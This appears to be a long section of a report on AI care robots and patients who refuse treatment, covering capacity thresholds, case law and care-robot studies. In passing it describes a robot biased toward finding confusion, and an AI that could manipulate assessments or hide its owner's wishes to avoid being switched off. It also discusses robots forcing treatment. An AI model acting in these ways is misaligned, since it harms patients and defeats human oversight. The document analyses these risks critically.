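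When there is no directive, doctors usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients answered hypothetical questions about their treatment and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Ditto and colleagues (2001) gave surrogates the patient's written directive, in some cases with a discussion, and their predictions were no more accurate.

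Surrogates are still useful. Many patients would rather have a relative decide, even if the relative chooses differently than they would have, and a relative can notice that the patient is in pain. But an AI that treats a relative's word as the patient's own will be wrong about the patient's wishes roughly a third of the time.

### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

If relatives guess a patient's wishes badly, a computer might guess better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler argued for a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about what treatment they would want in various conditions, and find which answers go with characteristics such as age or religion. When a patient lost capacity, the software would report what people like her tend to want. Wendler and colleagues had already shown in 2007 that one crude rule matched patients' answers about as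 often as their relatives did. The rule was to treat if there was at least a 1% chance that the patient would recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate.

Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and earlier choices so that it would draw on her values as well as her age and sex. They describe it as a kind of "digital psychological twin".

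AI predictions of patients' wishes have hardly been tested. A Swiss proof of concept published in 2025 used older people's survey answers to predict whether they would want resuscitation. In Seattle, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington was developing AI surrogates for a hospital, but by October 2025 no patient had used one. Survey answers are about imagined illnesses, and the patients whose real decisions matter most are unconscious or confused, so they can't say whether a prediction is right.

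A single accuracy figure can also hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 patients would want a life-saving treatment and 200 would refuse it. Software that always predicts "treat" is right 80% of the time but wrong about everyone who would refuse. Software that is right about 75% of each group correctly predicts 150 refusals, but it also predicts refusal for 200 people who want the treatment. If an AI withheld treatment based on those predictions, 57% of the people it left untreated would have wanted it. The second program is less accurate overall but far better at recognising refusals, and letting it decide alone would still be reckless.

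Many philosophers object that even a perfect prediction isn't a decision. The software might correctly report that 90% of women like the teacher would refuse a ventilator, but she never refused one. She might have been among the other 10%, or changed her mind while thinking it over. OpenAI's rule that a model must not treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made expresses much the same objection.

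Defenders answer that she can no longer decide, and her relatives' guesses aren't her decisions either, so doctors may as well use the best guess available. This seems right, but it suggests only a limited role for predictors. In England, a prediction could count as evidence of a patient's wishes when others decide in her best interests, but it couldn't bind them as a signed refusal does. She could give the prediction more weight by agreeing in advance to its use, since relying on the software would then be her choice.

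Mouchabac and colleagues see a danger in using an AI's predictions to keep a psychiatric directive up to date as circumstances change. A written directive already lags behind the patient's real preference because she wrote it earlier, and the AI would add a second gap between what she prefers and what it infers. If a clinician then relies on the inference to judge whether she can speak for herself, the error can grow until nobody listens to her real preference. They conclude that AI should only support the people who make the decision, and that patients should be free to have no AI involved.

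A care robot required to keep a patient alive shouldn't run the predictor, for the same reason that it shouldn't assess the patient's capacity. The robot could favour the emails in which the patient sounded cheerful.

It would be hard for any of these systems to predict what the man with the infection wants. Software trained on data from the general population would predict that he wants the antibiotic, because nearly everyone does and his church is small. A model trained on his letters might do better, if he ever wrote about medicine. The robot already has his unwitnessed note, which is better evidence than either prediction.

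## Overriding or deferring when capacity is uncertain

Suppose another patient has the same infection but has left no note and has no known religious objection. At two in the morning he is feverish and refusing the antibiotic. No doctor has assessed him, and his care robot estimates a 30% chance that he lacks the capacity to refuse.

### Weighing two mistakes

The robot could be wrong in two ways. If it defers and he lacks capacity, he may die of a decision he wasn't able to make. Call that loss D. If it overrides him and he has capacity, it has forced treatment on a man who was entitled to refuse it. Call that loss O. If p is the probability that he lacks capacity, the expected loss is p × D from deferring and (1 − p) × O from overriding. Overriding has the smaller expected loss when

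p × D > (1 − p) × O

or, rearranged,

p > O / (O + D)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the designer has to say how many wrongful overrides would be as bad as one wrongful deferral, but doesn't have to assign a value to a life. The last column of this table uses the average rates of incapacity from the review of capacity studies described earlier.

| Loss from wrongly deferring | Override when p is above | Groups whose average is already above it |
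|---|---|---|
| D = O | 50% | People with learning disabilities (68%) |
| D = 9 × O | 10% | Also nursing-home residents (44%) and medical inpatients (26%) |
| D = 99 × O | 1% | Also healthy older people (2.8%) |

At 30%, the robot defers to the feverish man if D equals O and overrides him on either of the other settings.

With a threshold of 1%, the robot would override a healthy older woman before she had said anything odd. It would also override most hospital patients even after a formal assessment, because an inpatient graded "definitely capable" in a good structured interview still has about a 2% chance of lacking capacity. The robot would therefore have no reason to ask the inpatient what he understands, since, as a National Academies text on medical testing explains, a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold.

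A designer who thinks no number of wrongful overrides could be as bad as one death has made D infinite, which sets the threshold at zero. Because the robot can never be completely certain that anyone has capacity, it overrides every refusal, just as it would with an unconditional survival goal.

The rule does rightly take into account how dangerous a refusal is. If a certain death counts 99 times as much as overriding a capable person, a 2% risk of death counts about twice as much as overriding one. The climber's assistant could then stop her only if it thought she was more than 34% likely to lack capacity.

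### Why the law uses a burden of proof

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* instead presumes that a person has capacity, so anyone who wants to override the feverish man must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that he lacks it.

This can be read as the expected-loss rule with D equal to O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives standards of proof from the same formula. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a dispute about money, the threshold is 50%.

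But a burden of proof differs from that calculation in what counts as evidence. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet most people think the organisers shouldn't win a lawsuit against him on that figure alone. A robot that treated the legal standard as only a probability threshold could override anyone with a learning disability without talking to them, since 68% is more than 50%. The 2005 Act prevents this by barring anyone from establishing incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

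Some philosophers think the dislike of bare statistics is a prejudice, since eyewitnesses are often wrong too. Others reply that a court should have all the evidence a conscientious investigation would find. That reply is especially strong here because the robot can talk to the man.

The Act's standard also stays the same as the danger grows, whereas the expected-loss threshold falls. Legislatures and courts choose different standards for different kinds of decision. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The US Supreme Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, and that the son shouldn't bear half of it because he had much more to lose than the state. It required "clear and convincing" evidence, which some theorists interpret as a probability of 75% to 80%. Under the expected-loss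 formula, that range would mean that wrongly confining someone is three to four times as bad as wrongly leaving them free.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues for weighing consequences. A doctor deciding whether to treat a suspected disease considers how likely it is, how much the treatment would help the sick and how much it would harm the healthy, and it would be strange to ignore any of these. Suppose the feverish man is 45% likely to lack capacity and will die by noon without the drug. On the balance of probabilities, his refusal stands. It would be hard to justify a rule that lets him die at 45% but saves him at 55%.

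The case for a burden of proof is strongest when whoever makes the estimate has a stake in it. The robot estimates p itself, and if it scores better when a refusal is invalid, it has an incentive to find confusion. With a threshold of 10%, it needs to find only a little, and almost anyone with a fever at two in the morning will be slightly confused. A burden of proof makes the robot produce evidence that somebody else can check. It also limits the damage from a wrong guess by the designer about D, since nobody can say with much confidence whether a wrongful deferral is nine or 99 times as bad as a wrongful override.

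Much of this conflict goes away if an expected-loss calculation determines how thoroughly the robot checks someone's capacity, and a burden of proof determines whether anyone may override the refusal. A 5% chance of incapacity is plenty of reason to ask a few questions or phone a nurse, but a poor reason to hold a man down. Doctors have long made a similar distinction between testing and treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and a higher one above which she should treat without further tests. Between the two, she should test. English courts can similarly make interim orders when there is reason to believe that someone lacks capacity, before anyone has proved it.

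### Emergencies and actions that can be undone

In an emergency, doctors may generally treat a patient without consent if he can't give it, waiting would endanger his life or health, and they know of no refusal. The usual justification is that most people would agree if they could. This exception covers a man the robot finds unconscious on the floor, unless it knows that he refused treatment while he had capacity. Georgette Malette's doctor couldn't rely on the exception because her card recorded such a refusal.

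The feverish man can speak, but it is unclear whether he has capacity. The 2005 Act gives people who treat such a patient protection from liability if they first take reasonable steps to find out whether he lacks capacity, and then reasonably believe both that he does and that the treatment is in his best interests. When treatment is urgent, asking a few questions may be enough. Anyone who restrains him must also reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to him, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Restricting his movement counts as restraint whether or not he resists, so a robot that locks him in his bedroom has restrained him even if he never tries to leave.

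A robot that puts the chance that he lacks capacity at 30% doesn't believe that he lacks it. The best argument for letting it act anyway is that some actions leave the question to be settled later. If he tries to walk out into the snow in his pyjamas, the robot could keep the front door shut for the twenty minutes a nurse needs to arrive, much as Mill's bystander holds the man back from the bridge only until he can warn him. Suppose that this delay is a hundredth as bad for a capable man as forced treatment, and that going out would kill him. Even if D equals O, the delay is justified once the chance that he lacks capacity exceeds about 1%.

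A 1% threshold is also dangerous, because nearly every old person is above it. A robot could justify one short delay after another until it had kept someone indoors for a month. So the designer should require some sign of confusion in that particular person before the robot delays them, set the delay's end before it starts, and let only a human extend it.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the argument from reversibility to a much longer delay. Nancy Cruzan had been unconscious since a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked a hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this, and her remarks to a housemate didn't meet that standard. The majority allowed Missouri to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop, because a mistaken decision to continue might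 be corrected later and a wrongful death could not.

Justice Brennan replied in dissent that wrongly continuing treatment is irreversible too, because the patient never gets back the years she spent in a condition she would have hated. Both sides had a point. After the ruling, more of Cruzan's friends reported things she had said, a Missouri judge allowed the feeding to stop, and she died that December. If continuing to feed her was a mistake, it was corrected, but not until almost eight years after the crash.

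Some treatments, such as amputating a foot, can't be undone if the patient turns out not to want them. But a smaller measure may give everyone time to find out what the patient wants. Removing dead tissue did this for C, the Broadmoor patient with gangrene, and he had agreed to it. An AI should look for a smaller measure that the patient will accept before anyone debates the irreversible one.

For other patients, such as Rosa Pindo Mulla or the man whose faith forbids medicines, the treatment itself is what wrongs them, and nobody can undo even one transfusion or tablet. An AI therefore has to judge reversibility by what the patient objects to. If he objects to the drug, a single dose given "for now" wrongs him fully, whereas a twenty-minute wait for a nurse hardly wrongs him at all. If the AI doesn't know why he is refusing, it shouldn't use the drug as a temporary measure.

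Delay can also decide the matter, because treatment continues in the meantime. Ms B's hospital could easily have switched off the ventilator keeping her alive, but it refused. The LSU Law Center's *Complying with a Patient's Refusal of Care* warns American doctors that they take a legal risk if they force life support on a patient while contesting the patient's decision in court. English law gives doctors more latitude to treat while a court decides, so a deadline matters more there.

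### When incapacity is certain

If p is 100%, the expected-loss rule seems to require the robot to always override, but only because the calculation so far has counted only mistakes. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) reviews the same objection to formulas for criminal trials, which is that they leave out the costs and benefits of correct verdicts. Even if people agree that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, reasonable assumptions about correct verdicts can put the threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%.

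Even when it is correct to override someone who lacks capacity, doing so means using force on a frightened person, so D has to be the benefit to that person minus the harm of the force. The retired teacher with pneumonia had a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 6% risk with forced injections. If her death counts as 100 and the force counts as 10, D is 34 − 10, or 24. Three weeks later, when the infection had reached her blood, force would have lowered her risk only from 97% to 88%, making D 9 − 10, or −1. Overriding her at that point would have done more harm than good even if everyone had been certain that she lacked capacity.

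In the best-known English example, a judge refused to let doctors amputate the diseased foot of Mr B, who lacked capacity. The judge, quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B [2015] EWCOP 60*, said that Mr B would soon die without an amputation, perhaps within days, and might live for a few years with one. Mr B had heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary for many years. According to Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?*, he kept resisting antibiotics even after doctors had detained him under mental health law. The judge observed that fighting on someone's behalf is different from just fighting them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity is not an off switch* welcomed the ruling for recognising the danger of treating incapacity as a sharp cutoff beyond which paternalism takes over.

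Hospitals face this choice often enough to have a checklist. In 2018 Rubin and Prager proposed seven questions about treating a patient who lacks capacity and objects:

1. How severe is the likely harm without the treatment?
2. How soon will it come?
3. How well does the treatment work?
4. What are its risks?
5. How will being forced affect the patient emotionally?
6. Why is the patient refusing, and can anyone address the reason?
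7. What would it take, practically, to carry the treatment out?

*Ethical Framework to Guide Decisions of Treatment Over Objection* (Fischkoff, Prager and colleagues, 2021) reviews 41 such decisions about 35 patients at a New York hospital. The ethics consultants advised going ahead in 26 (63%). They supported eight of ten invasive investigations, but only three of six proposals concerning dialysis, which a patient needs several times a week.

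Practical difficulty had the strongest association with the advice, followed by how soon the harm would come. If the illness was or might be life-threatening and the practical obstacles weren't high, the consultants always advised going ahead. One patient had a large brain tumour that threatened to kill him soon, and radiotherapy was in his medical interests. But it wasn't possible, because he had a history of psychosis and violence and staff would have had to sedate him repeatedly. The consultants rated the likely emotional harm of coercion as medium or high in 37 of the 41 cases, but this rating had no significant influence on their advice. With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also describes how only one team decides, and it can't show whether the team was right because there is no gold standard for judging its advice.

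If hospitals hold back from forcing treatment mainly because it is difficult in practice, care robots could remove that obstacle. A machine that doesn't tire could hold someone still for dialysis three times a week, so the seventh question would hardly ever count against force, but the patient would be just as frightened. A designer who copies the hospital's checklist should therefore give the fifth question much more weight than these consultants seem to have given it.

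The feverish man's case is comparatively easy once someone has established that he is delirious. In *Treatment Over Objection*, a guide for hospital psychiatrists, Howland and Cinderella (2024) contrast two patients. They oppose forcing treatment on one because it was disfiguring, not urgent and hard to carry out, and because of the patient's earlier statements. They favour force for the other because the need was urgent, earlier wishes supported treatment and it addressed the likely cause of the incapacity. An antibiotic might clear the feverish man's head, and he could then refuse the rest of the course himself. When a patient is likely to regain capacity and can safely wait, Fischkoff and colleagues prefer to delay until he can decide.

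Some places also require outside permission to override a refusal. The Hastings Center's *Should An Unrepresented Incapacitated Patient Be Treated Over Her Objection* explains that in New York, patients who lack capacity keep the right to object to treatment, and doctors must get a court order to treat them over an objection.

### What is different about an AI

A nurse who mistakes bluntness for confusion will wrong a few of her own patients. If an AI makes that mistake, it makes it in every home where a copy is running, and it makes it about the same kinds of people each time, such as those with an unusual accent or a small church. Asking a second copy doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If one films somebody who merely looks like the suspect, the other probably will too, so the second recording adds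 little. A second nurse is more like a camera across the street. (On the other hand, once someone notices an AI's mistake, the developer may be able to correct every copy within a week.)

Repetition also affects trust. In The Hastings Center's discussion of Ms. J, two ethicists commented that overriding a patient's objections can affect her family and community. A reader replied that a justified override has virtually no effect on trust. That may be true of one hospital, but if one robot holds its owner down, everyone else who bought that model will wonder whether theirs would do the same, and some will stop telling it when they feel ill.

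The robot may know better than a visiting doctor how the man normally talks, and so notice a sudden change first. But it may be unable to examine him properly, and it hears about his past mostly from him. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court rejected the criminal standard of proof partly because professionals, family and friends would keep watching a patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. A man who lives alone with a robot has no such people around him unless the robot calls them.

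The robot also has no legal authority. The 2005 Act protects "a person" who gives care under its conditions, and a robot isn't a person in law. Under the Act, even a human carer needs a court's decision or a formal authorisation to deprive someone of his liberty, with narrow exceptions. Whoever makes or runs the robot would presumably have to answer for what it did, and might find it hard to convince a judge that anyone had held a reasonable belief about the man at two in the morning.

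### Handing the decision over

All of this supports a simple policy in which the AI never overrides anyone and, when it has real doubts about a person's capacity, passes the decision to a clinician, who can go to court if necessary. This does little harm when the danger develops over hours or days, as with most infections. It also takes the final decision away from an AI that may have a stake in the outcome.

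For this to work, the AI has to accept the clinician's finding as a decision. If it treats the finding only as more evidence, it is applying the expected-loss rule again. Roughly one in six medical inpatients whom clinicians judge capable lack capacity, so an AI that overrides refusals whenever the chance of incapacity exceeds 10% would still override a patient the clinician had found capable.

The AI should also call someone who is free to decide in the man's favour, and pass on his exact words. Calling people to hold him down would itself be an override. But the AI shouldn't call too readily. If it called a doctor whenever p was above 1%, old people would get a visit each time they didn't take a tablet, and the doctors would soon stop coming.

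The serious objection to the policy is that help may come too late. Suppose a man with diabetes is confused because his blood sugar is dangerously low, and he swats away the nasal spray that would raise it. He has used the spray many times and has always been glad of it. The ambulance is forty minutes away, and he may have a seizure before it arrives. The spray would probably clear his head within 15 minutes. An AI that follows the policy by only calling for help and waiting may leave him with brain damage.

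In 2019 Parliament passed an amendment to the 2005 Act that describes emergencies of roughly this kind, though by 2022 ministers had brought it into force only for limited purposes. To detain someone for life-sustaining treatment, a carer would have to reasonably believe that the need was urgent and that there was no practicable time to go to a court or another authority first. A designer could allow an AI a similar but narrower exception. The action would have to be brief and low in risk, treat the likely cause of the confusion, and involve nothing the person is known to object to. The AI would have to call a human at the same time. Ideally the man would have agreed to this beforehand, and the designer can have someone ask him on the day the robot arrives.

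The feverish man doesn't fit the exception, because his infection leaves hours to get help and nobody has asked him what he would want. His robot should call the night doctor, repeat what he said, and leave the tablets within his reach. If the doctor doesn't answer, the robot should try someone else and not touch him in the meantime. This policy will eventually let a delirious man die who would have wanted the drug, and the company that sells the robot should tell its customers that.

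## Care robots and heart devices that meet refusals

The feverish man and his robot are invented, but since 2006 researchers have been building programs for patients who won't take their medicine. These programs can remind a patient, try to persuade him or call somebody, but they can't force him to take a tablet. For decades, implantable defibrillators have shocked failing hearts back into rhythm without the patient's permission for each shock, and doctors have had to work out what to do when a patient wants the device switched off.

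### One point on an autonomy scale

MedEthEx, the program that advises health workers about refusals, learned its rule from examples. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, describe it as an implementation of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. In the textbook's approach, a health worker has several duties, and any of them can give way to another when they conflict. MedEthEx uses three: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life and respecting autonomy. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 (the worst violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction).

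Two of the four training cases involve the same antibiotic and the same deadly infection. In one, the man's religious beliefs forbid medicines, and in the other, the man has an irrational fear of them, perhaps because a relative happened to die soon after taking one.

| Option | Preventing harm | Quality of life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again, with either man | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the religious man's refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
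| Accept the frightened man's refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |

The ethicist judged that the health worker should accept the religious man's decision but try again with the frightened man.

The program used inductive logic on the differences between the options' scores to find its rule about when to challenge a refusal. With both men, trying again scores 4 points higher than accepting the refusal on preventing harm and 4 points higher on quality of life. On autonomy, it scores 3 points lower with the religious man and 2 points lower with the frightened one. Under the rule, the worker should try again when accepting the refusal scores less than +2 for autonomy and also scores either below zero for preventing harm or −2 for quality of life.

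A worker who followed this rule would let a man refuse a medicine that only eased cold symptoms, even if he refused because of a false rumour. The rumour makes his decision less autonomous, but going without the medicine would harm him too little to justify overriding him.

The scores for the two men with the infection differ only by one point for autonomy, which the ethicist assigned. Without that difference, no rule based on the scores could have led the worker to treat the two men differently. So MedEthEx learned what to do once somebody has decided how autonomous a refusal is, but not how to decide that. Its user has to make that judgement about each new patient, which is much the same as assessing capacity.

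The ethicist's scores are also debatable. Both men refuse because of a belief their doctors don't share, and a sceptic might ask why a fear that began with a death in the family should count for less than a doctrine learned in childhood. The best answer is probably that the frightened man wants to live and is wrong about what the drug will do, whereas the religious man isn't wrong about any medical fact. But this makes it hard to score a frightened man who knows the drug is safe and still can't bear to swallow it.

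### From an adviser to a robot

Michael and Susan Anderson, two of the three researchers behind MedEthEx, later put a learned principle into a robot. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), they describe programming Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran, to bring patients their medicine. It can remind a patient, wait and remind him again, accept his refusal, or e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor.

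The overseer first tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that could come from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medicine could do, and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates its duties, and it recalculates as time passes. It reminds the patient when, under its principle, reminding is preferable to waiting. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

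Unlike the MedEthEx rule, the robot's principle has no condition about autonomy. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare, even though the Andersons assume that every patient is a competent adult. MedEthEx would therefore advise a nurse to accept the religious man's refusal, while the Nao robot would keep reminding him and then e-mail his doctor. None of the five pieces of information is about why he is refusing.

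This is reasonable for a robot whose patients have mostly just forgotten their tablets. The Andersons recognise that reminding a patient too often, or notifying the overseer too soon, violates his autonomy. E-mailing the doctor doesn't override the patient if the doctor only comes to talk. But a patient who has already told the robot that he objects on religious grounds will probably find the fourth reminder insulting, and the robot needs a way to record his objection and stop reminding him.

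The Nao robot was a first step towards EthEl, short for "ethical elder care", a robot that would use a similar principle to choose everything it did in a care home. In the typical day the Andersons describe, EthEl fetches drinks, finds a nurse for a resident in distress, gives another resident his ten o'clock medicine and goes back to its charger, and nobody refuses anything. The Andersons think a machine shouldn't make a decision alone where ethicists disagree about what is right. In *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), they hold the human designers, not the robot, responsible for what such a robot does.

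### A robot with an adjustable character

Care homes differ in how much they want a robot to insist, so Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a simulated robot with an adjustable character. In the simulation, a resident puts off a reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker at once, remind the resident again, or record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reads several times a week.

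The robot's character has three settings: how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours the resident's well-being, and how much risk it will take. Ramanayake and Nallur tried four combinations of these settings. They tested each combination with a painkiller, a blood pressure drug, and a medicine such as insulin, for which one missed dose can be fatal. In each test, the resident had previously missed either no doses or two.

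With the painkiller and no earlier missed doses, the robots acted differently depending on their settings. One kept reminding the resident, two recorded the missed dose after a couple more reminders, and the one set to give the most weight to well-being eventually alerted the care worker. With the insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident acknowledged a reminder and then didn't take the dose. They did the same with the blood pressure drug when the resident had already missed two doses.

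The settings stopped mattering because of how the robot decides when to break a rule. One of its built-in rules is to report a resident who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot may break this rule only if doing so fits its character and is supported by its library of opinions from a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. The practitioner favoured an alert for every missed dose of insulin. A family could therefore choose the robot with the greatest respect for autonomy, and it would still behave like the others when a life was at stake.

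An alert is a mild response, and it may well be the right one for someone who has missed his insulin. But the scale behind these decisions would be dangerous in a stronger robot. Obeying the resident scores +1, alerting the care worker −0.7, and physically restraining the resident −1. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the last, so the seventh scores the same as an alert. This does no harm in a simulation where the robot can't restrain anyone, but if a designer added arms and kept the scale, restraining the resident would score only 0.3 below alerting the care worker.

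Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. Every rating in the insulin cases was a 4 or a 5. The only rating below 3 went to a robot that kept asking a resident to take a painkiller. These ratings are weak evidence that the behaviour was right, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character and the expert opinion into account. When all four robots behaved identically over the blood pressure drug, one ethicist gave 5 to the robot that favoured well-being and 3 to two that favoured autonomy, because the ethicist had expected those two to act more in character. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the system to illustrate an idea and don't intend it for real use.

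### Guessing what is in the bag

Someone in a care home may also refuse protection by asking for something harmful. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a robot that would sometimes turn down such requests. It would use five steps, inspired by guide dogs, that Mirsky had set out with the computer scientist Peter Stone. Paster's team hadn't built the robot when they wrote the paper.

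Their example is Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring a bag from the next room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is closer. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, declines, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses of their proposal. They assume that Mohammed shares the robot's goal of keeping him healthy, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. The bag might also contain a phone that he wants to use to cheer himself up. The robot considers only three ways to relax (gum, meditation and smoking), so once he turns down the gum, it becomes too confident that he wants the cigarettes. This is the same problem as with the robot that could explain a refused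 antibiotic only as an error or a wish to die.

If Mohammed can walk to the next room, the robot has only declined to help him. Otherwise, it has deprived him of the bag because of a guess. It could avoid most of this problem by asking what he wants from the bag. If he said cigarettes, the home's ban on smoking would still apply.

### Language models that sit ethics exams

More recent tests examine language models, which can at least discuss a patient's reasons with him. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) tested their medical ethics against principles like those in Beauchamp and Childress's textbook. Most models did best on autonomy and justice but struggled with doing good for the patient, because they often put his autonomy, or fairness, ahead of the best medical outcome. Further training on medical material could substantially improve their scores for doing good. A care company that trains a model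 this way should check whether the training also makes the model quicker to argue with people who refuse treatment.

*MedConstBench* (2026) marks models' answers on a scale that resembles the one in MedEthEx. A panel of other language models gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on criteria such as whether it respects informed consent, gives enough information for a real choice or identifies possible harms. In MedEthEx an ethicist scored respect for autonomy. Here the language models do, but they score how well an answer discusses it, so an answer could do well on both autonomy and harm by treating each carefully. A robot holding a packet of antibiotics has to act, and a good essay about the patient's rights is only modest evidence of what the robot would do.

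Care homes that want to use such a robot also have few rules to follow. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and identified at least 60 broad ethical issues, but observed that nobody had developed relevant standards for using these robots in care. Cardiologists, by contrast, have long had guidance on switching off heart devices.

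### A device that shocks without asking

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running to the heart. It monitors the heartbeat and delivers an electric shock if it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes. Doctors first implanted one in a patient in 1980. The shock can save a patient's life, but patients who are awake often compare it to a kick in the chest.

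The device operates under about the simplest possible requirement to keep someone alive. It can't persuade or deceive anyone, and it can't detect whether its owner still wants it. If the woman with terminal cancer had one, it would keep correcting dangerous heart rhythms as her body failed, possibly several times in her last hour. Each shock would hurt, though it might extend her life a little.

Defibrillators have shocked many patients shortly before death. Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. The relatives reported that doctors had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases, and that eight patients received a shock in the minutes before they died. Relatives can misremember, but defibrillators also record the shocks they deliver. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) examined 125 defibrillators removed after death and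 found that 31% had delivered shocks in the last 24 hours of the patient's life. More than half of the patients with a do-not-resuscitate order still had the shocks switched on the day before they died.

The Heart Rhythm Society, an American professional body for heart-rhythm specialists, published guidance on this in 2010. The society says a patient with capacity may have the device switched off whether or not he is terminally ill, even if he will die as a result. If he lacks capacity, his surrogate has the same right. The society sees no ethical or legal difference between refusing a defibrillator and asking staff to turn off one he already has. It also encourages everyone with such a device to make an advance directive.

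The patient can't switch off the heart device himself. Trained staff do this from outside the body with a programming device, on a doctor's order, and the procedure is painless. An employee of the manufacturer may do it only under the direct supervision of medical staff. In an emergency, a magnet held over most defibrillators stops the shocks for as long as it stays in place.

The society holds that the right to refuse belongs to the patient and doesn't depend on the kind of treatment, even when a device has been inside him for years. Some people object that such a device has become part of his body, so turning it off is more like stopping an organ than ending a treatment. But if the defibrillator is part of his body, that seems to strengthen his claim to decide about it and weaken the hospital's.

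Another objection is that switching off the device kills the patient. This is hard to argue for a defibrillator, because switching it off has no immediate effect. The patient dies of a dangerous rhythm only if one occurs, and may die of something else weeks later. The objection is stronger for a pacemaker, which keeps the heart beating at a proper rate, because a patient who depends on one completely may die within minutes. Many doctors are more reluctant to turn off pacemakers for this reason. The society applies the same principles to both devices, reasoning that the underlying disease causes the death and the staff intend only to end a treatment the patient doesn't want.

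A doctor who objects to switching off a patient's heart device doesn't have to do it personally, but may not abandon the patient and should bring in a colleague who is willing. An English court asked the same of the doctors who would not switch off Ms B's ventilator.

Someone who has had five shocks in an afternoon may ask staff to turn the device off because he is in pain and terrified, and may want it back on a week later. Staff should also offer him drugs or different settings, which can often reduce the shocks. But his fear of more shocks isn't irrational in the way the frightened MedEthEx patient's fear was, because he knows exactly what the device does.

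A defibrillator must keep its owner alive, without exception, but people can tolerate this because the device can't resist being turned off. It can't cancel a clinic appointment, tell the cardiologist that its owner has seemed low lately or make him look confused during an assessment. An AI that ran the device and also managed his calendar and messages could do all three. A designer who wants to copy the defibrillator should give the AI no access to the off switch or to anyone who decides whether to use it.

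The defibrillator also shows what goes wrong when refusing takes effort. It stays on until somebody raises the subject of turning it off, and often nobody does. On the day the patient gets the device, and again if he becomes terminally ill, an AI could ask him what he wants and pass his answer to his doctor word for word.

### Forced medication in stories

The best evidence on how people judge a machine that overrides a refusal comes from Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, and read them a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on a patient who doesn't want it. The residents usually reacted with aversion and fear. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked about a human nurse instead, some thought forced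 medication would be even worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because the patient could at least ask for her reasons or appeal to her empathy.

Four experiments followed, each with 135 to 981 participants. Participants read a story set in 2035 in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse was either a human or a robot, and either forced the medicine on the patient or disobeyed the doctor. They then rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7.

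In every experiment, participants accepted force less from a robot nurse than from a human one. The gap was between 0.56 and 0.97 points in the first three. It remained when the story described the robot as good at its job, when the patient died the next day and when the doctor was also an AI. When the nurse left the patient alone, participants generally rated robots and humans about equally.

These effects are real but not very large. After setting aside the other factors, the choice between forcing the medicine and respecting the refusal accounted for 3% to 17% of the variation in ratings, and the extra penalty for robots that used force accounted for 2% to 6%. The exception was a human nurse described as incompetent, whom participants rated slightly higher if she followed the order to use force, presumably because they trusted the doctor's judgement more than hers.

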